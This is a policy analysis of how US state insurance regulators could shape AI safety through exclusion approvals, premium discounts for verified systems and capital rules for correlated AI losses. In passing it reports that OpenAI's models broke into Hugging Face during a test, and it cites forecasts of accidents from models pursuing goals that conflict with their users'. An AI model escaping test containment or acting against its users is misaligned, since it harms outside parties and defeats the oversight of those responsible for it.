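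Many states exempt policies for large commercial buyers from some or all of this review, on the theory that a company with its own risk manager can look after itself. The tests vary but usually involve the buyer's premiums, revenue or number of employees. New York lets specially licensed insurers cover large or unusual risks without filing their forms. Surplus lines policies are also largely exempt from review. The biggest AI developers would probably qualify for such exemptions, so commissioners have the most power over the forms used for smaller businesses.

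### What the exclusions remove

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach ISO's three AI exclusions to policies. Verisk described the exclusions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
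| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes claims such as defamation. Products and completed operations cover pays for harm caused by goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

ISO defines generative AI as a learning system or model that has been trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition covers every frontier model. Insuraviews found that the definitions in insurers' filings do not distinguish a company's internal AI tools from services it buys from others.

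The phrase "arising out of" could make the exclusions very broad. If a building contractor uses AI only for one estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later accident, CG 40 47 could remove the contractor's cover for the whole claim, as Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Courts may read the phrase more narrowly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case had yet shown how they would interpret it.

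The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with its own exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The word "development" matters to AI companies, and so does another part that excludes claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued a developer's directors for approving a reckless testing procedure, an insurer could use this wording to refuse the claim.

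The word "alleged" causes a different problem. A liability insurer usually has to pay for a customer's defense if the lawsuit describes something the policy might cover, even if the accusation turns out to be false. Under Berkley's wording, CSIS points out, a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. CSIS calls this excessive, and the rule seems to protect only the insurer. Berkley isn't alone in using such language. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI, and tells policyholders they may be able to negotiate.

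### How many exclusions the states approved

Three organizations have counted the filings. The news site The Information published its figures in April 2026, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names the insurers involved. Insuraviews looked at a much wider group of insurers that month. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state records through the end of July.

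| Who counted | What they counted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | Requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies | States approved more than 80 percent |
| Insuraviews | Generative AI exclusions filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026 | States approved just over 41 percent and refused less than 1 percent |
| Trades Coverage | State-level records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026 | 4,078 records, of which 2,369 (58 percent) were in force |

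None of these organizations explains why the approval rates differ so much, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Regulators had neither approved nor refused nearly 58 percent of the filings in the Insuraviews figures. Many were presumably still awaiting a decision, since the count included forms filed only days earlier. Others may come from file-and-use states, where a regulator can record a form as filed without formally approving it. Regulators approved at least 41 of every 42 filings that they either approved or refused. The Information counted requests from only three insurers, and they may have filed earlier.

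The total can also depend on whether someone counts each filing package once or every form in every state. For example, ISO put its AI exclusions into a multistate filing together with new forms on assault and human trafficking, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

Refusal is rare on any of these counts. An Insuraviews presenter said that new exclusions normally meet much more resistance, and concluded that regulators were treating these as a standard way to manage risk. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests in The Information's count. Trades Coverage found at least one exclusion on record in every state except Minnesota.

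According to Insuraviews, when regulators did refuse exclusions, they objected to wording that was too broad, defined generative AI poorly or not at all, freed the insurer from its duty to defend the customer, or conflicted with new state AI laws. The first three objections protect the buyer of the policy. The fourth might let a commissioner consider safety, but Insuraviews gives no example of a regulator who used it that way.

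Approval also doesn't mean the insurer will use the exclusion. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may apply only to risky customers. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but has no current plans to do so, according to CSIS. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cited the 2,369 records in force, but these records are filings that have taken effect, and a single filing could apply to thousands of policies or to none. The same month, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI.

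The filings show where insurers are most worried. About 40 percent of the AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's ordinary policy has reached its limit. Large companies build their cover from many such layers. If the upper layers exclude AI, a business could keep its basic policy and still have no cover for a large AI loss.

### Are insurers regulating AI by refusing to cover it?

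CSIS bases its claim that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" on a comparison with earlier risks. It argues that insurers eventually offered workers' compensation, car and cyber cover to customers who accepted certain conditions. For AI, they have started with exclusions and have not yet produced a standard policy with safety conditions.

In the paper, Gregory Allen blames this mainly on insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. One of his remedies is for governments to license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the research. Allen's explanation is still plausible, because a Lloyd's market survey also found that insurers collect little information about customers' AI use. The sponsorship is a stronger reason for caution about the claim that verification is the remedy insurers most need.

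One table in the CSIS paper is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, and compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. CSIS describes the table as a map of what insurance does not cover, but businesses buy several policies because each one covers different things. If every one of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one policy, the table would still show 98 exclusions. The more worrying finding is that a few AI risks have no cover under any of the eight policies.

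Abraham and Sharkey think that fears about the insurability of AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They forecast that AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, and argue that existing liability policies already cover AI losses without naming them. They also recommend considering each kind of liability separately. An insurer might be unable to price copyright claims over training data, for example, but could still cover injuries caused by a machine that uses AI.

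The exclusions could undermine the argument about existing policies because they are designed to end silent cover, but they don't end all of it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that directors and officers policies may pay when a company overstates what its AI can do, and that cyber or property policies may pay when an AI failure interrupts business. Fenwick, another law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing these policies too, often by changing a definition rather than adding an obvious exclusion. These changes are easy to miss when counting AI exclusions.

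Some insurers already sell cover specifically for AI, as Abraham and Sharkey predicted. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for AI cover. But the new cover is patchy. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI policy from an admitted insurer that would replace what contractors are losing. When ISO excluded cyber losses, by contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies.

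A specialist policy doesn't necessarily bring closer supervision either. Testudo, which launched its AI liability cover in January 2026, planned to insure businesses that use generative AI without requiring what Big "I" describes as invasive, time-consuming audits. It also planned not to cover AI developers, on the grounds that they could rely on technology errors and omissions policies. Such cover would help a business that has lost its general liability protection but would put little pressure on the model's developer.

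Parts of the insurance industry doubt that broad exclusions will last. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often only one cause of a familiar kind of loss, and that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes. Brokers make their living by finding cover for clients, so they have reason to oppose exclusions. But McMullin also expects some insurers to hold back from using them, since nearly every business uses AI and a policy that excludes it is less attractive. On the other side, Verisk's Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude AI might refuse to insure the customer at all.

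So far, insurers have mostly asked for permission to withdraw cover rather than withdrawn it. Renewals in 2027 should show how many customers actually lose cover. But CSIS is right that a blanket exclusion gives nobody a reason to make AI safer, and Abraham and Sharkey's optimism about the supply of insurance doesn't address that point.

### Approving an exclusion on conditions

Insuraviews predicts that AI exclusions will split into two kinds, blanket exclusions and ones that restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an outsider can audit. If so, a commissioner who wanted to promote safety could encourage the second kind without having to invent it. CSIS similarly suggests that California's elected commissioner could press insurers to restore cover, or charge less, for AI systems that meet a recognized standard. It says a single commissioner could start this under existing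 authority.

That is probably true of encouragement. A requirement would be harder to defend. Suppose an insurer files Berkley's wording in California, and the commissioner replies that she will approve it only if it leaves in place cover for any AI system that an independent body has verified. The insurer could accept, but it would have other choices:

- It could withdraw the filing and leave the policy silent. Its customers would keep whatever cover they had, but they would keep it whether or not their AI was safe.
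- It could decline to renew customers who rely heavily on AI, or raise their premiums as far as the state's rate rules allow.
- It could move those customers to a surplus lines company.
- It could challenge the condition as something the insurance code does not authorize.

Such a condition would work best if the insurer badly wanted the exclusion but also wanted to keep the customer. It would be least effective for the customers that insurers are most afraid to cover, who are likely to include frontier developers.

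The refusals so far suggest a more modest approach, closer to the commissioner's normal job. A regulator could insist that an exclusion apply only when AI caused the loss, and that the insurer keep paying for the defense until someone has established the cause. This would leave more AI losses with insurers, who would have more reason to ask how their customers use AI. They might still ask very little, as cyber insurers did for years.

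Restoring cover for verified systems would also require careful drafting, because a liability policy typically lasts a year and a developer may update its model several times before it expires. The form would have to specify whether a verification survives an update and who must prove that the system met the standard on the day of the accident. Restoring cover could also increase the insurer's exposure to a single failure. If only a few models qualified, businesses would have a reason to choose them, and one defect could produce claims on all their policies at once.

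Connecticut would be an obvious place to try the idea. Its insurance regulator was among those that approved the most AI exclusions, and in June 2026 the state enacted a pilot program that will license up to five organizations to verify AI systems from July 2027. Verification will carry defined weight as evidence in a lawsuit. But the Department of Consumer Protection will run the program, and CSIS describes no link between it and the insurance regulator's review of forms. The regulator could at least cite the new law as evidence that the legislature considered verification useful if it wanted to argue that restoring cover for verified systems served public policy.

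### Who would feel the pressure

Most of the exclusions fall on deployers rather than developers. In the Trades Coverage data, 97 percent of the records (3,955 of 4,078) were for kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. A building firm that loses cover for its AI estimates can stop using the software or check its output more carefully, but it cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic improve the security of a test environment.

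A conditional exclusion could give deployers more influence over developers than a blanket one. If an exclusion applies to every model, a developer gains nothing from being safer than its competitors. But if customers keep their cover only when they use a verified model, verification becomes a selling point. The developer would pay for it once, and every business customer whose policy has the conditional exclusion could benefit. This is the best argument for using form approval to influence developers, who wouldn't need to buy any insurance themselves.

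Its usefulness would depend on what the verifier examined. A deployer's insurer cares about accidents that lead to claims against the deployer, such as a harmful answer from a chatbot or an agent that deletes a client's files. A standard written for that insurer might not cover whether the developer can contain its models during testing or protect them from theft. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they were running in OpenAI's own test, so no deployer's policy was involved. A commissioner who wanted to address that kind of risk through policy wording would need the verifier to inspect the developer as well as the product, and deployers' insurers would have little reason to pay for the extra work.

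Commissioners will soon have another set of forms to consider. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for agentic AI, systems that take actions on their own. CSIS wants regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be before these new forms spread. That is also the easiest time for a commissioner interested in safety to ask for a version that restores cover under certain conditions, because insurers would not yet have filed the blanket wording in nearly every state.

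## Regulating premiums: whether safer AI developers could be made to pay less

Commissioners also review what admitted insurers charge. Unlike a blanket exclusion, premiums can reward care, because an insurer can charge a careful company less than a careless one. State law allows the difference if the insurer can justify it, which is hard to do for AI developers.

### What an insurer has to show

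State laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it would give the insurer an unreasonable profit, although many states presume that competition prevents this. A rate is inadequate if it would not cover the insurer's expected claims and expenses.

The ban on unfair discrimination lets premiums differ only as much as expected costs do. If an insurer expects one AI company's claims to average $10 million a year and another's $7.5 million, it can charge the second about a quarter less. In principle, charging both the same could be unfair to the safer company, but regulators rarely force insurers to distinguish between customers.

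An insurer cannot give a discount simply because the customer's precautions benefit the public. Under this test, a developer that spends heavily to stop a foreign government from stealing its models gets no discount for that spending if a theft would never lead to a claim on the policy.

Insurers support their rates with claims records, engineering tests and computer models. California requires more than most states. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must justify prices with "objective, verifiable data" in a public process, according to a statement by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, published by InsuranceNewsNet as *Californians need protection against insurance industry's use of artificial intelligence algorithms*. Developers might not want their unpublished safety tests in a filing that competitors can read.

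Many states also let an underwriter adjust the filed rate for a business customer based on factors such as its management or safety equipment. The limit is often 25 percent in either direction. An admitted insurer could therefore charge a careful AI company less without filing a special AI discount, as long as it treated similar companies alike.

### Few developers and few claims

Actuaries usually estimate future claims from past ones. A common rule treats a record as fully reliable once it contains 1,082 claims. With that many independent claims, the observed frequency has about a 90 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the true one. An actuary gives a shorter record only partial weight:

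weight on the company's own record = √(number of claims ÷ 1,082)

If a developer had ten claims, its own claims record would get a weight of about 10 percent in setting its premium. For a bakery, the other 90 percent would come from the records of thousands of other bakeries. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an actuary has no similarly large group to use for a developer.

Rare disasters are even harder to price. Suppose five developers each operated for three years without one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record would be consistent with a yearly risk of up to 18 percent per developer, and it could not show that one of the five was a quarter safer than the rest.

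Past claims may also be a poor guide to the risks of new models. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect that as models improve, fewer accidents will result from a model's lack of ability. But they think accidents caused by a model pursuing goals that conflict with its user's could become more common and more severe. An insurer that based premiums on last year's claims might therefore charge too much for the first kind of accident and too little for the second.

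The claims would not be independent either, since many businesses rely on the same few models. If one defect produces a thousand claims, an actuary learns little more from them than from a single claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organization GovAI, warns that dependence on a few providers could lead to correlated losses. It also argues that ordinary actuarial methods will struggle to keep pace with the technology. CSIS cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment that applied nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and whether the insurer can see what its customer is doing.

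An insurer could set a developer's premium using engineering judgment, as nuclear insurers did in the 1970s. But a regulator who wanted to require a discount for a particular precaution would need evidence that it reduced losses.

### California's wildfire discounts

Under a 2022 California regulation, admitted insurers that price homes by wildfire risk must give discounts for precautions such as a fire-resistant roof, ember-resistant vents, and a five-foot strip around the house cleared of anything flammable. Homeowners also get a discount if their community takes part in a recognized fire prevention program. Insurers must tell owners their wildfire risk score, and owners can appeal it.

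The insurance department chose the precautions but let each insurer propose the size of its discounts and justify them in a rate filing. Insurers can use laboratory tests and computer models as evidence, which helps because few houses burn in a typical year. The rule is a useful precedent for AI because it allows this kind of evidence and because the department adopted it by regulation, without waiting for a new statute.

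Its effect on homeowners is much less certain, because there is little good evidence that the discounts have persuaded many of them to do the work. The savings are often too small to pay for it. An owner who pays $4,000 a year and gets a 10 percent discount saves $400, and would need 25 years to recover the cost of $10,000 of work. In 2025 California also created a grant program to help owners pay for fire-safe roofs. Alabama combines discounts for storm-resistant houses with grants of up to $10,000, and owners there have certified tens of thousands of homes, but it is hard to separate the effect of the discounts from that of the grants.

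Car insurance provides better evidence that a discount can change behavior. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study became 30 percent safer while their insurer monitored them. Driving more carefully cost them almost nothing, and the insurer could measure the result directly, such as by counting how often they braked hard. Most serious precautions at an AI developer are expensive, and an insurer can't measure their effect as easily.

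Fire researchers can set fire to a test house to see which roof survives, and a roof that passed last year is probably still the same. Testers can attack an AI model in a similar way, but the developer may change the model before the policy expires, and testing the model reveals little about the developer's own security.

### What an AI discount would depend on

Weil and colleagues suggested tying premiums to safety standards and certification. The insurer could then rely on a specialist's assessment of the developer, if the standard covered the accidents the insurer would have to pay for.

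One insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already works this way. It requires customers to obtain certification under AIUC-1, its standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators repeat the checks every quarter, which suits a product that changes during the life of a policy. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. But the scheme is too new to show whether certified agents cause fewer claims, and a regulator would want that evidence before requiring other insurers to give a discount. A standard for agents would also do little about accidents inside a developer's own tests, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

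Several governments have started to build a public version, using the government-approved verifiers that Fathom proposed, which it calls independent verification organizations.

| Scheme | Who approves the verifiers | What verification is for | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Department of Consumer Protection | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Enacted; takes effect in October 2027 |
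| Ohio, House Bill 628 | Attorney general | A presumption against liability | Still in committee in early August 2026 |
| California, SB 813 | Verifiers must meet criteria in the law | Assessing compliance with state law | Signed in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body | Meeting a duty that the act would place on large developers | Discussion draft released in June 2026 |

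The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026) sets up the Connecticut pilot in one section. That section takes effect on October 1, 2027, three months later than CSIS reports, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. Applicants for the five places each propose which harms they will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how they will measure the results. A verifier must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use.

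The act makes verification admissible when a private party sues over an injury or property damage of the kind the verifier checked for. It doesn't specify how much weight verification should carry, although CSIS says verified systems will gain "defined evidentiary weight" in civil lawsuits. A company can't use verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. The act's section on verification does not mention insurance.

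Ohio's bill would give verified companies much stronger protection. Courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for harms in the category the verifier had checked. An injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or concealment of a serious risk discovered later. The bill would also create an AI safety council in the attorney general's office (Maisva 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). A House committee held hearings on March 3 and 11, and a representative of Fathom testified in favor of the bill at the second (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this month.

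This protection complicates the case for a discount because a law that makes lawsuits harder to win reduces a liability insurer's costs even if the customer's AI injures just as many people. An Ohio insurer could then justify a lower premium under the ordinary rate test without showing that verification had prevented any harm.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating verifiers, while AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not conduct audits covered by the laws. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add a separate California regime while national and international standards were still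 developing. Before the signing, CSIS described SB 813 as protecting certified systems from some liability, but Xinhua's account of the final law mentions no such protection.

Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company can comply with the law and still be likely to have accidents, so an insurer would need to show that companies passing the audit have lower expected claims.

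Only the federal draft would require frontier developers to use a licensed verifier. Companies that develop cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one within a year of enactment and again every six months. Insurers could then see regular reports on the companies whose risks are hardest to assess, if those companies agreed to share them.

### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

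Weil objects that developers would select and pay their own verifiers. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, when securities issuers shopped around for favorable ratings. An AI developer could avoid verifiers known to be strict, and verifiers that needed the business would become lenient.

CSIS replies that the rating agencies were "supervised by no one", whereas verifiers would need a public license. It says that Connecticut and Ohio both forbid verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them, and that Ohio would remove the liability protection from a company that misled its verifier. CSIS also argues that an insurer that relied on a verifier would still be risking its own money.

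The last point is the strongest, because an insurer can charge more or refuse cover if it distrusts the verifier. The other points are weaker. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over rating agencies in 2006, but that was too late for many of the ratings that failed. The Connecticut act requires verifiers to have policies against conflicts of interest, but contrary to CSIS, it doesn't ban them from owning shares in their clients. A ban wouldn't solve Weil's problem, since a verifier can depend on a client's fees without owning its stock. The act may even encourage developers to shop among verifiers, because its five verifiers could each propose a different level of acceptable risk.

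The act provides some protection against this. The department decides which proposals to accept, and it can revoke its approval if a verifier's process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes harm that exposes a serious flaw in the process. But if that harm is a disaster, revoking approval afterwards would be too late.

A discount would be easier to trust if the insurer, or a pool of insurers, chose the verifier and paid it out of the premium. The verifier would then have more reason to please the party that pays for accidents. A commissioner could also require insurers to report claims separately for each verifier's clients, which would eventually reveal a lenient verifier. That could take many years with so few frontier developers, but it might work sooner for the thousands of businesses that use their models.

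### The proposal for California's commissioner

CSIS proposes that California's insurance commissioner encourage insurers to lower prices or restore cover for certified systems. It argues that this would create more demand for verification than any of the audit requirements state legislatures were then considering.

The wildfire rule supports the view that the commissioner's existing powers are enough to start. If an insurer filed a discount for certified AI systems, with evidence that those systems produce fewer claims, the commissioner could approve it and invite other insurers to file similar ones. Requiring every insurer to offer a discount would be harder to defend until such evidence exists. A requirement would also not reach developers that buy coverage in the surplus lines market, where the state does not review rates.

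The proposal is therefore more realistic for deployers that buy ordinary policies from admitted insurers. But a dental practice that pays $3,000 a year for liability cover would save only $300 from a 10 percent discount, which is unlikely to determine its choice of AI model. It might choose one model over another if doing so let it keep its cover for AI accidents.

Timing is another problem. California's insurance department reviewed nearly all of the rate filings under its recent home insurance reforms in less than 120 days, which its *2025 Annual Report of the Commissioner* calls the fastest review the state has ever had. A developer can update its model in that time. The filing would therefore have to describe a standard that applied to successive models, and leave the verifier to decide whether each new version met it.

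California will soon have a new insurance commissioner, who would have to take this up. Jane Kim, an attorney, consumer advocate and former San Francisco supervisor, won the November 3 election and will replace Ricardo Lara, who could not run again because of term limits (Jergler 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). On December 4 she was still commissioner-elect and had just named her transition advisers (Insurance Journal 2026, *People Moves*).

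Jane Kim campaigned on affordable insurance, greater transparency from insurers and disaster cover for everyone. Her goals for her first 100 days center on faster claim payments and changes to auto insurance, according to *California Insurance Commissioner — Jane Kim Pushes 100-Day Reform Plan* (Kyeongjun Kim, 2026). None of these priorities concerns AI companies, but her wildfire plan suggests that she accepts the principle behind a safety discount. The plan would create a mandatory public program that bases premiums partly on each home's risk and invests some of its reserves in prevention.

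Kim will also inherit the department's work on insurers' own use of AI. The survey and workshop the department announced in November could lead to new rules, according to the Oakdale Leader's *Effort focuses on safeguards for AI in insurance*. She could add questions about the AI companies that insurers cover, but voters elected her to deal with the cost of home and car insurance, so she has little political reason to start there.

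### How much a discount would be worth

Even a generous discount would be small for a frontier developer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. If an insurer charged 5 percent of the limit for a policy of that size, the premium would be $15 million a year, and a 25 percent discount would save $3.75 million.

To justify that discount, the insurer would have to show that risk falls by more than 25 percent. If 30 percent of the premium pays for expenses and profit that stay the same, the other $10.5 million covers expected claims, which would have to fall by $3.75 million, or 36 percent.

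Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, but the $3.75 million saving would not pay for much of it. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, the saving would pay for fewer than four. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the federal draft, takes in $3.75 million in less than three days.

The discount also looks small compared with the sales a developer would gain by releasing a model earlier. If a new model would bring a smaller developer an extra $100 million a year, or about $274,000 a day, a two-week delay for safety testing would cost it slightly more in sales than the discount would save. For a larger company expecting an extra $5 billion a year, the discount would cover less than seven hours of delay.

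| Maximum payout | Premium at 5 percent | Value of a 25 percent discount |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $625,000 |
| $300 million | $15 million | $3.75 million |
| $4 billion | $200 million | $50 million |

The first row shows the most cover that specialist AI insurers currently offer one customer. At $4 billion of cover, the discount would pay for a team of 50 safety researchers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated its work on data, standards and monitoring. Insurers would also need enough capital to pay a claim of that size, possibly at the same time as claims from thousands of businesses using the same model.

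## Solvency rules: capital, stress tests and correlated AI losses

Commissioners have a stronger legal basis when they ask whether an insurer can pay its claims, because they don't have to argue that insurance law also protects the public from AI developers. The main concern is accumulation risk. If thousands of an insurer's customers rely on the same model, one defect could produce more claims at once than the insurer can pay. Surplus lines insurers based in the United States must also meet their home states' solvency rules.

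### How much capital an insurer must hold

States used to set fixed minimum amounts of capital that took little account of an insurer's size or risks. In 1994 the NAIC adopted a formula for property and casualty insurers called risk-based capital. Feldblum, in *NAIC Property/Casualty Insurance Company Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, called it a major advance in solvency regulation but complained that the NAIC had done little to explain it. In outline, the formula is:

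required capital = R0 + √(R1² + R2² + R3² + R4² + R5² + Rcat²)

R0 covers the insurer's stakes in affiliated companies, R1 the bonds it owns, R2 the shares it owns, and R3 the money that reinsurers and others might fail to pay it. R4 covers the risk that past claims will cost more than the insurer has set aside, and R5 the risk that new policies will cost more than their premiums. Rcat covers natural catastrophes. The full formula also has other adjustments, including a small addition for operational risk.

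The square root assumes that these risks are largely independent, so an insurer is unlikely to suffer the worst of all of them in the same year. Charges of $300 million and $400 million therefore combine to $500 million rather than $700 million. If regulators added an AI charge of $300 million, the total would rise to only about $583 million:

√(300² + 400² + 300²) ≈ 583

The insurer would need $83 million more, little more than a quarter of the new charge. For a large insurer whose other charges combined to $5 billion, the same AI charge would add only $9 million. For a specialist whose other charges came to $100 million, the requirement would rise to $316 million. An AI charge would therefore most affect the specialists that sell affirmative AI cover, and would hardly affect a large general insurer with silent AI throughout its policies.

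The authorized control level is half of the combined figure, and a state's response depends on how an insurer's actual capital compares with it. Kentucky's regulation, available on Justia, sets the company action level at twice the authorized control level. Other states use the same steps.

| Level | Share of authorized control level | Before the AI charge | After the AI charge | What happens below it |
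|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | 200% | $500 million | $583 million | The insurer must file a plan to improve its finances |
| Regulatory action | 150% | $375 million | $437 million | The commissioner examines the insurer and can order corrections |
| Authorized control | 100% | $250 million | $292 million | The commissioner may take control |
| Mandatory control | 70% | $175 million | $204 million | The commissioner must take control |

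Most insurers hold far more capital than these minimums require, partly to keep a good credit rating, so a slightly higher threshold might not change their behavior.

### Own-risk assessments, examinations and guaranty funds

Larger insurers must also carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) at least once a year. They identify their main risks, test whether they have enough capital to withstand them and send the commissioner a confidential summary. The requirement generally applies to insurers with at least $500 million in annual premiums and to groups with at least $1 billion, so a small insurer specializing in AI risks could be exempt.

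An insurer mostly chooses its own scenarios for the ORSA, so it can test the failure of a widely used AI model or leave that out if its managers are more concerned about other risks, such as hurricanes. A commissioner who noticed the omission could ask for an explanation, which makes the ORSA the easiest place for regulators to start asking about AI.

State examiners also inspect an insurer's finances in detail, usually at least once every five years and sooner if they see trouble. They can interview managers, read reinsurance contracts and bring in outside specialists at the insurer's expense. An examiner could ask which customers depend on the same AI provider and how the insurer knows. But a five-year cycle is too slow for AI. An insurer that had its last routine examination in 2021, for example, was examined before ChatGPT existed.

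If an admitted insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders' claims up to a cap, commonly $300,000 or $500,000 per claim. Workers' compensation claims usually have no cap. Most funds raise the money afterwards by charging the surviving insurers, often up to 2 percent of their premiums a year. Many funds refuse claims from very wealthy policyholders, or make them repay what the fund spends on their behalf.

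A frontier developer could therefore expect little help from a guaranty fund. Someone with a $5 million judgment against a small AI company might get $300,000 from the fund and have to pursue the company for the rest. An AI failure that bankrupted one insurer would probably also hurt the other insurers that have to pay for the fund.

### Ten thousand policies and one faulty model

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will stay close to that average, with a standard deviation of about $10 million:

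$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

With $30 million of capital on top of the expected claims, the insurer would run short in fewer than two years out of a thousand.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause a claim. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other year.

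| | Independent claims | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $1 billion |
| Capital needed on top of expected claims | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy, at 8 percent | $240 | $79,200 |

The expected loss is $10,000 per policy in both cases, but the second insurer would have to charge almost $90,000 per policy to hold enough capital and earn 8 percent on it. Few customers would pay that for $1 million of cover. Selling twice as many policies would not help, because the worst loss would also double, to $20 billion.

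The insurer's record would give little warning, because there is a 90 percent chance that ten years would pass without a claim and the business would look extremely profitable. The formula's charge for new policies depends mainly on the type of insurance and the amount of premium, so it would be about the same for both insurers. Part of the charge reflects each insurer's own past losses, so ten years without a claim could even reduce it.

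If the failure occurred and the insurer had no assets left, a guaranty fund that capped payments at $300,000 each would pay the 10,000 policyholders at most $3 billion of their $10 billion in claims.

Real insurers are somewhere between these extremes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of the business market for model access, a figure from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. But the report considers accumulation risk from AI low at present, or manageable through exclusions. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and companies often fix new flaws quickly. A backup helps during an outage but can't undo bad advice a model has already given to thousands of customers.

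### What the capital rules count today

The catastrophe charge does not cover cyber or AI losses. It began with hurricanes and earthquakes, and NAMIC's *Wildfire Risk Now Part of Property/Casualty RBC Formula* reports that regulators have added wildfire and will turn to severe convective storms next. The agenda in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital (E) Working Group* (2026) also included flood, but had no item on cyber or AI. Cyber and liability policies do count toward the ordinary charges for premiums and reserves, but those charges don't depend on how many customers use the same AI model.

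The ordinary charges can be lower for insurers that spread their business across several types of insurance. This makes sense if a bad year for one type is unlikely to be a bad year for another. But a faulty AI model could cause claims under cyber, professional liability, and directors and officers policies at the same time.

Regulators want tested models before they add a new risk to capital requirements, as their work on wildfire shows. They reviewed wildfire models in 2021 and 2022, then ran a second analysis in 2025 in which four modeling companies used the same data on insured property. The results were more consistent than in the first analysis, which gave the regulators enough confidence to propose a capital charge for wildfire. AI's behavior changes faster than a forest's, and there is no comparable set of tested models for AI risk.

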